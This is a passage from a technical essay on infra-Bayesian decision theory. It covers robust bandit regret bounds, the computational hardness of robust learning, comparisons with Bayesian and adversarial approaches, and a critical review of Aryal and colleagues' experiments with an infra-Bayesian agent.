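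### The Bayesian's reply: richer priors

A Bayesian can answer that Bob's prior is poor and should include Omega's character as a hidden variable. Suppose Bob starts with probability 0.01 that Omega is hostile and reads his policy, and 0.99 that it picks at random. If he considers only the current round, he should bet until the probability of hostility exceeds 0.095, by the same calculation as for the coin. If he wins only 5 of his first 20 bets, the probability of hostility rises to about 0.12 and he stops.

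The most ambitious prior of this kind is Solomonoff's, and it does better than Kosoy's example of a partly patterned sequence would suggest. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) study sequences in which some bits follow a computable rule and the others are arbitrary, perhaps uncomputable. In one example, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. They prove that Solomonoff induction predicts the patterned bits with probability approaching 1, even if no hypothesis in the prior describes the sequence. The result holds only for a normalized version, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to one. The raw probabilities sum to less than one because some programs stop producing output, and without rescaling the method can fail on patterns as simple as the repeated bits.

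A predictor with a rich prior can therefore learn part of a world that it can't describe as a whole, at least when the task is only to predict, but the arbitrary bits slow the learning. For a fully computable sequence, the sum of the errors is at most roughly proportional to the length of the program that produces it. For a pattern within an arbitrary sequence, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that the sum of the squared errors is finite, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though slowly. If the classifier's program runs within a fixed time limit, their bound for classification is polynomial. Their example is distinguishing black-and-white films from colour films, where the rule is simple but any realistic distribution over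 films is very complex.

Making a prior broader doesn't always help. Ryabko constructs an uncountable class of hypotheses by taking a coin with a one-third chance of 1 and giving each typical sequence of tosses its own hypothesis. Each hypothesis agrees with the coin as long as the data follow its sequence and predicts a third symbol forever after any deviation. Every Bayesian mixture over this class has about twice the loss of the best hypothesis on some sequences, while a simple predictor from outside the class does essentially as well as the best hypothesis on all of them. A mixture can't give a fixed positive weight to uncountably many hypotheses, so the earlier bound no longer applies. Other standard ways of combining predictors also appear to fail on this class, so Ryabko doesn't treat the failure as a defect of Bayesian methods in particular.

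The better answer to the Bayesian is that Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, and a version that can run, however many hidden variables it includes, has to leave out every hypothesis too complex for the agent to compute. Kosoy described this to Filan as a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity. A Bayesian may reasonably say that probabilities are meant to express the agent's uncertainty and don't have to match the world, but that doesn't restore the guarantees.

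Sets also make it easier to prove that an agent learns a partial pattern. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) takes a countable list of convex sets of distributions and constructs a forecaster that converges to any set on the list that contains the true distribution. This convergence is weaker than in the merging-of-opinions theorem, but Kosoy's result also covers noisy patterns, such as even-numbered bits that are 0 with probability 0.8 regardless of the earlier bits, because the distributions with this property form a convex set. Whether Solomonoff induction always learns such a pattern was still an open problem when *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* appeared.

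### Partial descriptions that are true

Infra-Bayesianism replaces realizability with the requirement that the truth lie inside one of the agent's sets. Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with a robot that works around people. The robot can describe its own movements and its handling of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe people's behaviour only with a set of distributions. If its model were a single distribution, it would almost certainly be false, whereas a set can contain the true distribution even though the robot has no idea which member that is.

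For a law, the requirement applies to each policy separately. If $\mu^*_\pi$ is the true distribution over histories when the agent follows $\pi$, the law $\Lambda$ is true when $\mu^*_\pi \in \Lambda(\pi)$ for every $\pi$. It follows immediately that

$$E_{\mu^*_\pi}[R] \;\ge\; \min_{\mu \in \Lambda(\pi)} E_\mu[R],$$

so the agent's expected reward is never below the value that a true law gives its policy. Ingrid's law is true in this sense even if Omega is hostile. Every distribution in her set comes from an Omega that ignores her policy, so none of them describes the hostile Omega for all policies at once. But whichever policy she follows, the questions that Omega asks fit one of them.

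One way to build such laws is to start with a prior over detailed hypotheses that are too complex to use and replace each with a simpler set that contains it. The agent can then be wrong about nearly every detail as long as one of the sets includes the truth.

This is a much weaker requirement than realizability, but a partial description can still be false. For the coin with doubling runs, an agent might suppose that each toss matches the one before with probability at least 0.9. This is right for nearly every toss, but at the start of each new run the true probability of a match is 0, so the truth lies outside the set. A description saying only that every run after the first lasts at least two tosses would be true, but it determines only 9 of the first 1,023 tosses. The set of all distributions always contains the truth, but it guarantees only the worst reward that the agent's policy could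 ever earn.

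## Regret guarantees for partly specified hypotheses

An agent's expected reward can't fall below the value that a true law gives its policy. But the agent doesn't know at the start which of its laws are true, so it may choose a policy with a low value. Results on robust bandits, which Kosoy first called imprecise bandits, put an upper bound on how much reward an agent loses while it learns. They are the theory's most developed guarantees for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world.

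### From ordinary bandits to robust ones

In an ordinary stochastic bandit, each option, or arm, has a fixed reward distribution that the learner doesn't know. Regret after $T$ rounds is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm, minus the learner's expected total reward.

The standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner pulls that arm more often. The chosen arm is either a good choice or has too high a score, which pulling it soon corrects. With $K$ arms, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can beat $\sqrt{KT}$ by more than a constant factor. The average regret per round then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

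A robust bandit gives each arm a credal set in place of a distribution. The learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm, and the game runs as follows:

1. Before the first round, an adversary picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from the list and keeps it secret.
2. In each round $t$, the learner picks an arm $x_t$.
3. The adversary picks any distribution from the set $h^*(x_t)$. It may pick a different one each time, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
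4. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and receives the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$.

The benchmark is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis:

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)], \qquad R_T = T\,V^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r(x_t,y_t)\right].$$

Suppose there are two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The left arm gives 1 with probability 0.6. The right arm's probability of giving 1 can change from round to round, and the learner has two hypotheses about its range.

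| Hypothesis | Left, worst case | Right, worst case | Benchmark for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: right pays with probability 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 600 |
| High: right pays with probability 0.8 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 800 |

If the wide hypothesis is true and the adversary holds the right arm at 0.5, a learner that pulls right 100 times and left 900 times has an expected total reward of 590, a regret of 10. If the high hypothesis is true, a learner that always pulls left has a regret of 200. Regret can also be negative. If the wide hypothesis is true but the right arm pays with probability 0.9 throughout, a learner that always pulls right has an expected total reward of 900, which is 300 above the benchmark.

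With so few arms, existing theory is enough. The learner can run Exp3, the algorithm for adversarial bandits that also solved the repeated Newcomb-like problems, without knowing the hypotheses. Exp3's usual bound limits its regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight. The arm $x^*$ with the best worst-case value has an expected reward of at least $V^*$ in every round, whatever the adversary does. So the best fixed arm earns at least $TV^*$ in expectation, and the same bound also limits robust regret. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 167.

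### Many arms and structured hypotheses

Exp3's bound grows with the number of arms, so it gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many. Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Two roads run from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The planner assumes that the expected number of trips on the third road and the expected number of leisure trips are both constant, but knows neither number. How residents divide their leisure trips between beach and cinema may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

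A hypothesis here is a pair of values for the two unknown constants, and its credal set contains every distribution whose averages equal those values. For any timing of the lights, in the worst case all the leisure traffic goes through the intersection where it waits longer. Stochastic bandits don't fit this problem because the division of trips follows no fixed distribution. Adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms require each day's reward to depend on the arm in a regular way, such as linearly, but drivers may switch destination abruptly once a red light exceeds a certain length.

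Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms, for hypotheses that meet four conditions. Each credal set restricts only the expected outcome. The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and can't change too steeply. Finally, a limited number of parameters specifies the hypothesis, and the equations are linear in those parameters. Apart from a term that hardly grows with $T$, the bound is

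$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6}\, \sqrt{T}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithms, $D_Z$ is the number of parameters and $D_W$ the number of equations. $R$ measures how badly scaled the equations are, and $S$ measures the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the set of possible outcomes.

To see why the angle matters, suppose the outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is its horizontal coordinate, and each hypothesis fixes its expected height. At an expected height of 1, the point must be at the top of the disc and the reward is 0. At 0.99, the worst expected reward is −0.14, so an error of 0.01 in the learner's estimate changes the worst case by 0.14. Near the middle of the disc, the same error would hardly change it. Kosoy proves that some dependence on both $S$ and $R$ is unavoidable.

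The restriction to equations excludes many natural partial descriptions, such as "this arm pays with probability at least 0.8". If the learner sees only its reward, a linear equation either fixes the expected reward or leaves it completely open, so hypotheses that narrow the expected reward without fixing it need richer feedback. Allowing inequalities can also make learning extremely slow. In one of Kosoy's constructions, the hypotheses approach single inequalities, the arms form a sphere in $D$ dimensions, and regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. With 21 dimensions the exponent is 0.9, and halving the average loss could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

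In some problems, regret grows more slowly than the general bound. For example, it grows only logarithmically with $T$ if, under every hypothesis, the best arm's worst case exceeds the best case of every inferior arm by a fixed margin. The two-arm example has no such margin, because under the wide hypothesis the right arm's reward could be anything up to 1.

### Which hypotheses an agent can learn

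Appel and Kosoy ask more generally when a learner can keep regret below some power of $T$ with exponent less than 1. They allow any convex sets and adapt the decision-estimation coefficient from the theory of ordinary bandits. The coefficient is roughly the loss a learner has to accept in a round against hypotheses that its actions can't distinguish from its current estimate within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A good action should either earn nearly the best reward or help rule out hypotheses.

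The learner succeeds if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the learner can estimate the environment well enough. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no learner can succeed. The upper and lower bounds on regret don't always match. For instance, when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the upper bound is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$, leaving aside regret from estimation.

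When hypotheses are sets of distributions, two of them can be true at once. In the two-arm example, the wide hypothesis is true whenever the high one is, so evidence for the high hypothesis never refutes the wide one. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure distance in one direction only, by how far the estimated distribution lies outside a hypothesis's set.

Their estimator works like a prediction market. It assigns a bettor to each hypothesis and sets prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If a hypothesis is true and the prices contradict it, its bettor reliably makes money. This can't go on for long, because no bettor can own more than the total. If each round's error is measured as a squared distance between 0 and 1, then with a million hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the prices' total error is at most about 19, however many rounds there are.

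Accuracy in this sense isn't enough for good decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an arm earns at least 0.7, the arm actually earns 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction fits the hypothesis but overstates the reward every time. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits from such overestimates, which forces the prices down.

For the linear problems in Kosoy's thesis, this method reduces the dependence on the number of parameters from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. It also covers robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary picks the next state and reward from a set that depends on the current state and action. In this setting, an "arm" is a complete policy for an episode. With finitely many states and actions, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in the number of episodes, compared with $T^{2/3}$ in the best earlier result. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm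 isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its regret.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, which Kosoy wrote with Vinayak Pathak in October 2026, gives the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems with infinitely many arms. The arms form a ball, the possible outcomes form another ball, and the reward is linear. Under each hypothesis, the expected outcome $m$ of the arm $x$ satisfies linear equations $Cm + Bx + d = 0$. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

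Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler algorithm whose regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. It combines an arm and an outcome into a single vector $(1, x, y)$. The true equations confine the vectors $(1, x, m)$ to a flat subspace, which the learner doesn't know. The learner approximates the part it has seen with an ellipsoid, which starts as a small ball around the origin, and plays in blocks of $n$ rounds:

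1. For each arm, list the outcomes $y$ for which $(1, x, y)$ lies in the ellipsoid. These are the expected outcomes that the learner currently considers possible.
2. If some arm has no such outcomes, choose it. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst listed outcome gives the highest reward.
3. Play the chosen arm $n$ times and average the outcomes.
4. If the vector for that average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, leave the ellipsoid alone.

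The algorithm is optimistic about the adversary. A short list of possible outcomes leaves out some bad ones, so its worst case tends to look better than the true worst case. When the adversary uses an outcome that isn't on the list, the learner discovers it and enlarges the ellipsoid. The learner never finds out about options the adversary never uses, but it loses nothing to them. It can therefore do well without identifying the true hypothesis.

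To bound the regret, consider the two kinds of block separately. Averaging $n$ outcomes leaves an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. If a block doesn't enlarge the ellipsoid, the average reward was at least as good as the learner expected, so the block loses at most about $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. There are at most $T/n$ of these blocks, for a total loss of about $T/\sqrt{n}$. A block that enlarges the ellipsoid may lose as much as order $n$. But each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume can't grow indefinitely, so the number of such blocks is of order $\log n$. The total is about

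$$n \log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and setting $n = T^{2/3}$ makes both terms roughly $T^{2/3}$.

For a million rounds, this means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for an algorithm of order $\sqrt{T}$. But the constants matter, because with ten-dimensional arms and outcomes the proof allows up to 643 blocks that enlarge the ellipsoid, more than the 100 available. The theorem therefore guarantees little about a run of this length, though it does show how regret grows over very long runs.

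The faster algorithm penalizes outcomes outside the ellipsoid instead of excluding them, and it ends a block as soon as the average outcome is far enough outside it to be informative. Kosoy and Pathak report that the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, found this improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$.

### How quickly the problem becomes hard

Small changes to this setting make it NP-hard, so an efficient learner would give efficient algorithms, possibly randomized, for many problems that computer scientists believe have none. One such change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious limitation, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. Replacing the ball of arms with a cube also makes the setting NP-hard, as does letting the coefficients of the outcome in the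 equations depend on the arm.

In all three cases, even an agent that knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best arm, unless problems believed to be hard are easy after all. For the cube, Kosoy and Pathak show that finding it would solve the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In an ordinary linear bandit on a cube, a learner that knows how each coordinate affects the average reward can set each one to its better extreme. So moving from a single expected reward to a worst case can make an easy planning problem intractable.

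Easy planning doesn't make low regret easy to achieve either. In another of their constructions, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of $k$ points in a network, and the best arm is that same group, so an agent that knows the hypothesis also knows the best arm. But the adversary can show the learner the same network in every round, which is consistent with every group whose points are all linked to one another. To keep its regret low, the learner has to find such a group itself, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

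### Linear bandits as a special case

Stochastic linear bandits are among the best understood bandit problems. Each arm is a vector $x$, and its expected reward is $\theta^{T} x$ for an unknown vector $\theta$. Kosoy and Pathak recover this problem by treating the reward as the outcome and imposing one constraint, that its expected value $y$ equals $\theta^{T} x$.

The resulting credal sets each contain more than one distribution. If an arm's average reward is 0.2 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, its set contains the distribution that always gives 0.2, the one that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and every other distribution with the same mean. The adversary can switch among them in every round, but they all have the same expected reward. The minimum expected reward over the set is therefore $\theta^{T} x$, and the robust benchmark equals the ordinary one.

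The adversary can use the linear bandit's actual reward distribution every time. The learner then sees the same things and has the same regret as in the ordinary problem. Any algorithm for the robust problem is therefore also an algorithm for linear bandits, with the same guarantee. In 2008, Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved that every algorithm for linear bandits has a worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm for the robust problem can do better, so Kosoy and Pathak's rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

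This is more useful than the agreement on singleton sets, which leaves open how well an agent can do when its sets are larger. The reduction to linear bandits transfers a theorem to the new theory and establishes how fast regret must grow for a whole class of robust problems. It also exposed a gap in the first results for linear bandits with $D$-dimensional arms, where Kosoy's 2024 bound grows like $D^2\sqrt{T}$ and the known optimum is $D\sqrt{T}$. In ten dimensions, guaranteeing the same average loss under the weaker bound takes 100 times as many rounds. Appel and Kosoy improved the factor from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$, which matches the classical dependence on dimension.

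None of this favours maxmin over other rules for choosing with sets, which agree with it here too. But the results do show that partial descriptions needn't slow learning much. At least in this class, an agent facing an adversary with many options can match the classical growth rate in $T$.

### What earlier theories compare the learner with

Regret bounds can look alike even though they compare the learner with different things.

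| Approach | Benchmark | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic bandits | The arm with the highest average reward | A fixed average for each arm |
| Adversarial bandits | The best fixed arm in hindsight | Few arms, or rewards that vary regularly across arms |
| Agnostic learning | The best policy in a chosen class, in the true environment | A small or simple class of policies |
| Learning in zero-sum games | The value of the game | An opponent limited to the moves of the game |
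| Robust bandits | The best worst-case value under the true hypothesis | A hypothesis whose sets contain the truth |

The benchmark for robust bandits is essentially the value of a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The value is the most that a player can guarantee against any opponent. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband had already studied regret against this value for learners that repeatedly play a game with unknown payoffs. Kosoy shows that their setting is a special case of robust bandits, and notes that Exp3 has a better general bound there than their algorithm. For these games, her new result is the logarithmic bound for problems with a margin.

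Tian and colleagues had taken a similar approach to games with many steps in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2021). They obtained the $T^{2/3}$ bound that Appel and Kosoy later improved, and proved that regret can grow exponentially with episode length if the benchmark is the best policy in hindsight.

A combination lock illustrates the difference between the two benchmarks. Suppose an episode consists of 20 two-way choices, and an opponent gives a reward of 1 only if the choices match a secret sequence. If the secret never changes, the best sequence in hindsight earns 1 per episode, but a learner has to try about half a million sequences, on average, to find it. Under the worst-case benchmark, the opponent could draw a new secret each episode, so no policy can guarantee an expected reward above about one in a million per episode. The learner then has almost no regret from the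 start, but only because the benchmark is so close to zero.

The same is true to a lesser degree with the two arms. Suppose the learner's list contains only the wide hypothesis, and the right arm in fact pays with probability 0.9 in every round. A learner that always pulls left earns 600 in 1,000 rounds and has no robust regret, although the best fixed arm would have earned 900. For any set of arms, the worst-case benchmark is never higher than what the best fixed arm in hindsight would have earned. Kosoy acknowledges that her notion of regret is weaker and presents this as the tradeoff for weaker assumptions about how rewards depend on the arm.

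Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best policy in some class. This benchmark is harder to meet than the one for robust bandits if the class contains the policy with the best worst case, but may be easier if it doesn't. According to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic guarantees for bandits work when the class is small, but become very weak when it is large and can be impossible when it is infinite. In reinforcement learning, most agnostic problems need too much data. Robust bandits avoid these difficulties by assuming that some hypothesis on the list is true, even if it leaves most of the world unspecified.

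Robust Markov decision processes also existed long before infra-Bayesianism. Appel and Kosoy point out that most research on learning in them assumes that each set of possible distributions is a ball around a central distribution and that the learner trains on the centres, typically in a simulator. In 2013, Lim, Xu and Mannor let the agent learn from the robust environment itself, but each set either contained a single distribution or was already known to the agent. An infra-Bayesian learner has to discover the sets as it acts, which is a clearer advance than the worst-case benchmark.

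### Is worst-case choice too pessimistic?

Most environments aren't adversarial, so critics object that an agent that assumes the worst will do needlessly badly in them. An agent that took this assumption to the extreme could never plan anything, because it couldn't rule out a disaster in the next few seconds.

As with the two-button machine, though, the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and one hypothesis may put a low upper limit on the probability of that disaster. In the two-arm example, suppose the agent has a single pull and gives the wide and high hypotheses a probability of one half each. The right arm is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, so the agent prefers it to the left arm, which is worth 0.6. The agent prefers the right arm whenever the high hypothesis has a probability above one third.

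Over many rounds, the agent benefits from every true hypothesis on its list. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret against all the hypotheses must earn, on average, nearly as much as the most favourable true one promises:

$$\text{average reward} \;\ge\; \max_{h \text{ true}} V_h \;-\; \text{a term that shrinks with } T.$$

If the right arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 in every round, both hypotheses are true, and the learner has to earn close to 0.8 per round. The wide hypothesis doesn't lower this requirement to 0.6.

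The algorithms behind these bounds don't maximize value under a prior, but their guarantees also imply a bound for the infra-Bayesian agent, which does. Suppose some learner has worst-case regret of at most $B$ under every hypothesis. The agent's policy minimizes the prior-weighted average of these regrets, so its own average is at most $B$. Each regret is nonnegative, because the adversary can always hold the agent to the benchmark. The agent's regret under a hypothesis with prior probability $\zeta(h)$ is therefore at most $B/\zeta(h)$. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and even odds, Exp3's bound of 167 limits the agent's regret to about 333, if the agent may randomize. If the high hypothesis is true, the agent expects at least 7,667, compared with the benchmark of 8,000.

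This answers the objection that the agent prepares only for disaster, but the agent can still miss easy gains. In the same environment, Exp3 approaches 0.9 per round, while the infra-Bayesian agent is guaranteed only 0.8 because no hypothesis on its list supports a higher guarantee. A designer can add narrower hypotheses, and this may weaken the statistical guarantees only modestly. In Appel and Kosoy's estimator, going from 2 hypotheses to 100 raises the limit on total error from about 6 to about 10, again with a 1% chance of failure. But the designer has to think of the right regularities, and the agent has to be able to compute with them. If a harmless environment follows a pattern that isn't on the list, the agent isn't guaranteed to benefit from it.

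## An implementation tested against Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues ran four tests on their infra-Bayesian agent, most of them alongside Bayesian agents. Every test uses one-step problems, in which each round consists of a single choice and only the agent's knowledge carries over to the next round. Three of the four would give the same result if the agent assumed the best about everything it didn't know instead of the worst. The fourth depends on the agent's pessimism, but a Bayesian with a moderately cautious prior would pass it too.

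Only an infradistribution's minimal points affect its values, so the program stores just the corners of the set they form, as one can store a polygon by its vertices. Updating creates no new corners. For a bandit, two numbers summarize the record of each arm, how often the agent pulled it and how often it gave a reward. In every round, the program evaluates a list of candidate policies, some of them randomized, and follows the one with the highest lower expectation.

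### The one-member check

The first test uses four two-armed bandits with fixed payout probabilities. The second arm is better in all four, by different margins. A Bayesian agent and the infra-Bayesian agent start with the same list of possible payout probabilities and weight them equally. The infra-Bayesian agent's belief has a single member, which averages over that list.

The two agents' curves coincide exactly for cumulative regret and for the probability of choosing the second arm. Aryal and colleagues gave both agents the same random seeds, so luck could not create or hide a gap. The match makes it unlikely that the code for updating and choosing contains an error that affects one-member beliefs. But the test does not check the minimum, and rival rules for choosing with sets would also pass it.

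### Two arms with known ranges

The second test uses the bandit whose arms pay with shifting probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison is certain that the true pair of probabilities is one particular corner of the allowed region. The second arm is better at three of the four corners, so only an agent certain of (0.7, 0.4) pulls the first. That agent does worst when the true pair is (0.3, 0.8), losing 0.5 per round relative to the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent does worst at (0.7, 0.4), where it loses 0.3. This difference is the reported advantage in worst-case regret, and it comes from comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian who is certain of something the evidence doesn't support. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that point priors aren't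 the only classical choice.

Almost any method would pass this test, because the second arm's range is the first arm's range moved up by 0.1, which gives it a better worst case, best case and midpoint. A uniform prior and minimax regret also pick the second arm, as would a program that mistakenly used "max" in place of "min". The test would have been informative if the first arm's range had been 0.3 to 0.9 and the second's 0.4 to 0.6, because maxmin would still pick the second arm, while a uniform prior and minimax regret would pick the first.

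Aryal and colleagues add that the agent should keep pulling the second arm even if the first repeatedly pays more, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. Safety doesn't require that much caution here. Suppose the first arm pays with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4 for 10,000 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent earns 4,000 in expectation, while Exp3 earns at least 6,833 by its usual bound. Whatever the adversary does, Exp3 earns at least 3,833 in expectation, because the second arm never pays with probability below 0.4. An agent can therefore give up at most 167 of its guaranteed 4,000 and keep the chance of earning far more.

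### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

The third test is Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when accuracy is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the better policy on both sides of this threshold. At exactly 0.55, both choices and every random mixture of them earn 5.5.

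This result distinguishes the agent from one that follows causal decision theory, but from few others. The program contains the full payoff matrix and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent has nothing to learn. Each policy has only one distribution, so taking the worst case changes nothing, and maximizing expected utility over policies gives the same answer by the same calculation. Aryal and colleagues accept that an evidential agent also takes one box, but say it does so for the wrong reason. The simulation can't support that distinction because it records only choices.

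They report that the same approach also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game. Death in Damascus is a somewhat better test because its best policy is to choose a city at random, which ordinary value-based learners can't settle on. But the agent again knows the rules in advance. The program also can't handle problems with an observation before the choice, which excludes XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, where causal and evidential theory have more difficulty.

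### A bandit with a trap

The last test is the only one where the set of hypotheses changes what the agent does. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is a trap that sometimes gives a reward of −1,000. The agents know that both kinds of world are possible.

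The reported regrets imply that each run lasts 100 rounds and that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull earns 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the other arm. In a safe world, the better-paying arm earns 0.4 more per pull.

The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the two kinds of world in a set without assigning them probabilities, though it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm gives more reward. Aryal and colleagues ran two types of Bayesian agent. The greedy type takes the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities and acting as if it were true.

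| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
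| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

A regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with the right prior typically pull it once while learning which arm gives more reward, then stay with the other arm. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulls it about 64 times in the median run.

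The wrong prior does so much damage because the Bayesian agent discovers its mistake too late for this to help in a run of 100 rounds. A reward of −1,000 is impossible in a safe world, so the first catastrophe proves that the world isn't safe, and the agent switches arms. But with a 1% chance per pull, it takes 69 pulls before a catastrophe is more likely than not to have happened. Meanwhile, each pull without one slightly strengthens the agent's belief that the world is safe.

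The infra-Bayesian agent's row is identical to that of the greedy Bayesian with the right prior, including the confidence intervals. As in the example of the walker with the umbrella, one member of the set is worst for every option. Let $q$ be the probability that a given arm is the better-paying one. Pulling it is worth $0.3 + 0.4q$ in a safe world and $0.3 - 9.6q$ in a risky one. The risky world is never better for either arm, so for each pull the agent acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the world is risky.

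A much weaker belief in the risky world would be enough to avoid the trap. If the agent gives that world a probability $\rho$, an arm with probability $q$ of being the better-paying one is worth $0.3 + q(0.4 - 10\rho)$. Once $\rho$ is above 0.04, the greedy choice is the arm with the lower $q$. A Bayesian who thought there was a 10% chance of a trap would therefore have avoided it about as well as the infra-Bayesian agent did. The agents that failed gave the risky world a probability of 1%, when its true probability was 99%.

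The Bayesian agent's hypotheses include both kinds of world, with exactly the right payout probabilities, and only the weights it gives them are wrong. So the test doesn't involve non-realizability either, although Aryal and colleagues motivate their work with it and describe the failing agents as misspecified. The experiment shows something narrower, that an agent that puts the danger in a set instead of giving it a weight doesn't need to know how likely it is. This is still useful to a designer who has no idea whether traps are common, because they don't have to choose a probability for them.

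The designer can still get the set wrong. If it leaves out the risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the trapped arm, as any other agent would. Including too many worlds can be just as harmful. Suppose a cautious designer adds a third kind of world, in which the worse-paying arm is the trap. For an agent that has worked out which arm pays more, the worst cases are now 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for the better-paying arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. It therefore prefers the better-paying arm, which is the one actually trapped. If it may randomize, it pulls each arm half the time. A Bayesian who gave the original trap a probability of 0.1 and the new one 0.001 would value the arms at about −0.3 and 0.29 and avoid the trap. It can do so because its probabilities make the new trap much less likely than the original, information that the set leaves out. An infra-Bayesian agent could use this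 information if each kind of world were a separate law, but it would then need the probabilities again.

### What caution costs

Where nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100. An agent that always took the better arm would expect to earn 70, so the infra-Bayesian agent forgoes more than half the available reward. Its caution persists because the worse arm is never trapped, and pulling it gives no evidence about whether the better arm is trapped.

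The percentiles make caution look slightly worse than it is. When only 1% of worlds are risky, the table omits most of the runs with large losses because they lie beyond the 95th percentile. The catastrophe rates allow a rough estimate of what these runs add to the average loss. If 1.5% of runs each contain one loss of 1,000, the average loss is 15 per run. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids that loss but gives up about 39 per run in the safe worlds, so the Bayesian agent still does better on average.

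The order reverses somewhere between 1% and 99%, and a rough calculation puts the break-even point at about 6% of worlds being risky. The calculation compares a cautious agent, which always takes the worse-paying arm, with a bold one, which takes the better-paying arm until the first catastrophe. It assumes that both know which arm is which. The cautious agent loses 40 in a safe world and nothing in a risky one. The bold agent loses nothing in a safe world and about 609 on average in a risky one, where it makes an average of 63.4 trapped pulls. Someone confident that the share of risky worlds is well below 6% should prefer the Bayesian. Someone who can't say whether it is 1% or 50% has a reason to prefer the set, provided that a loss of 40 is tolerable.

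### An experiment that would discriminate

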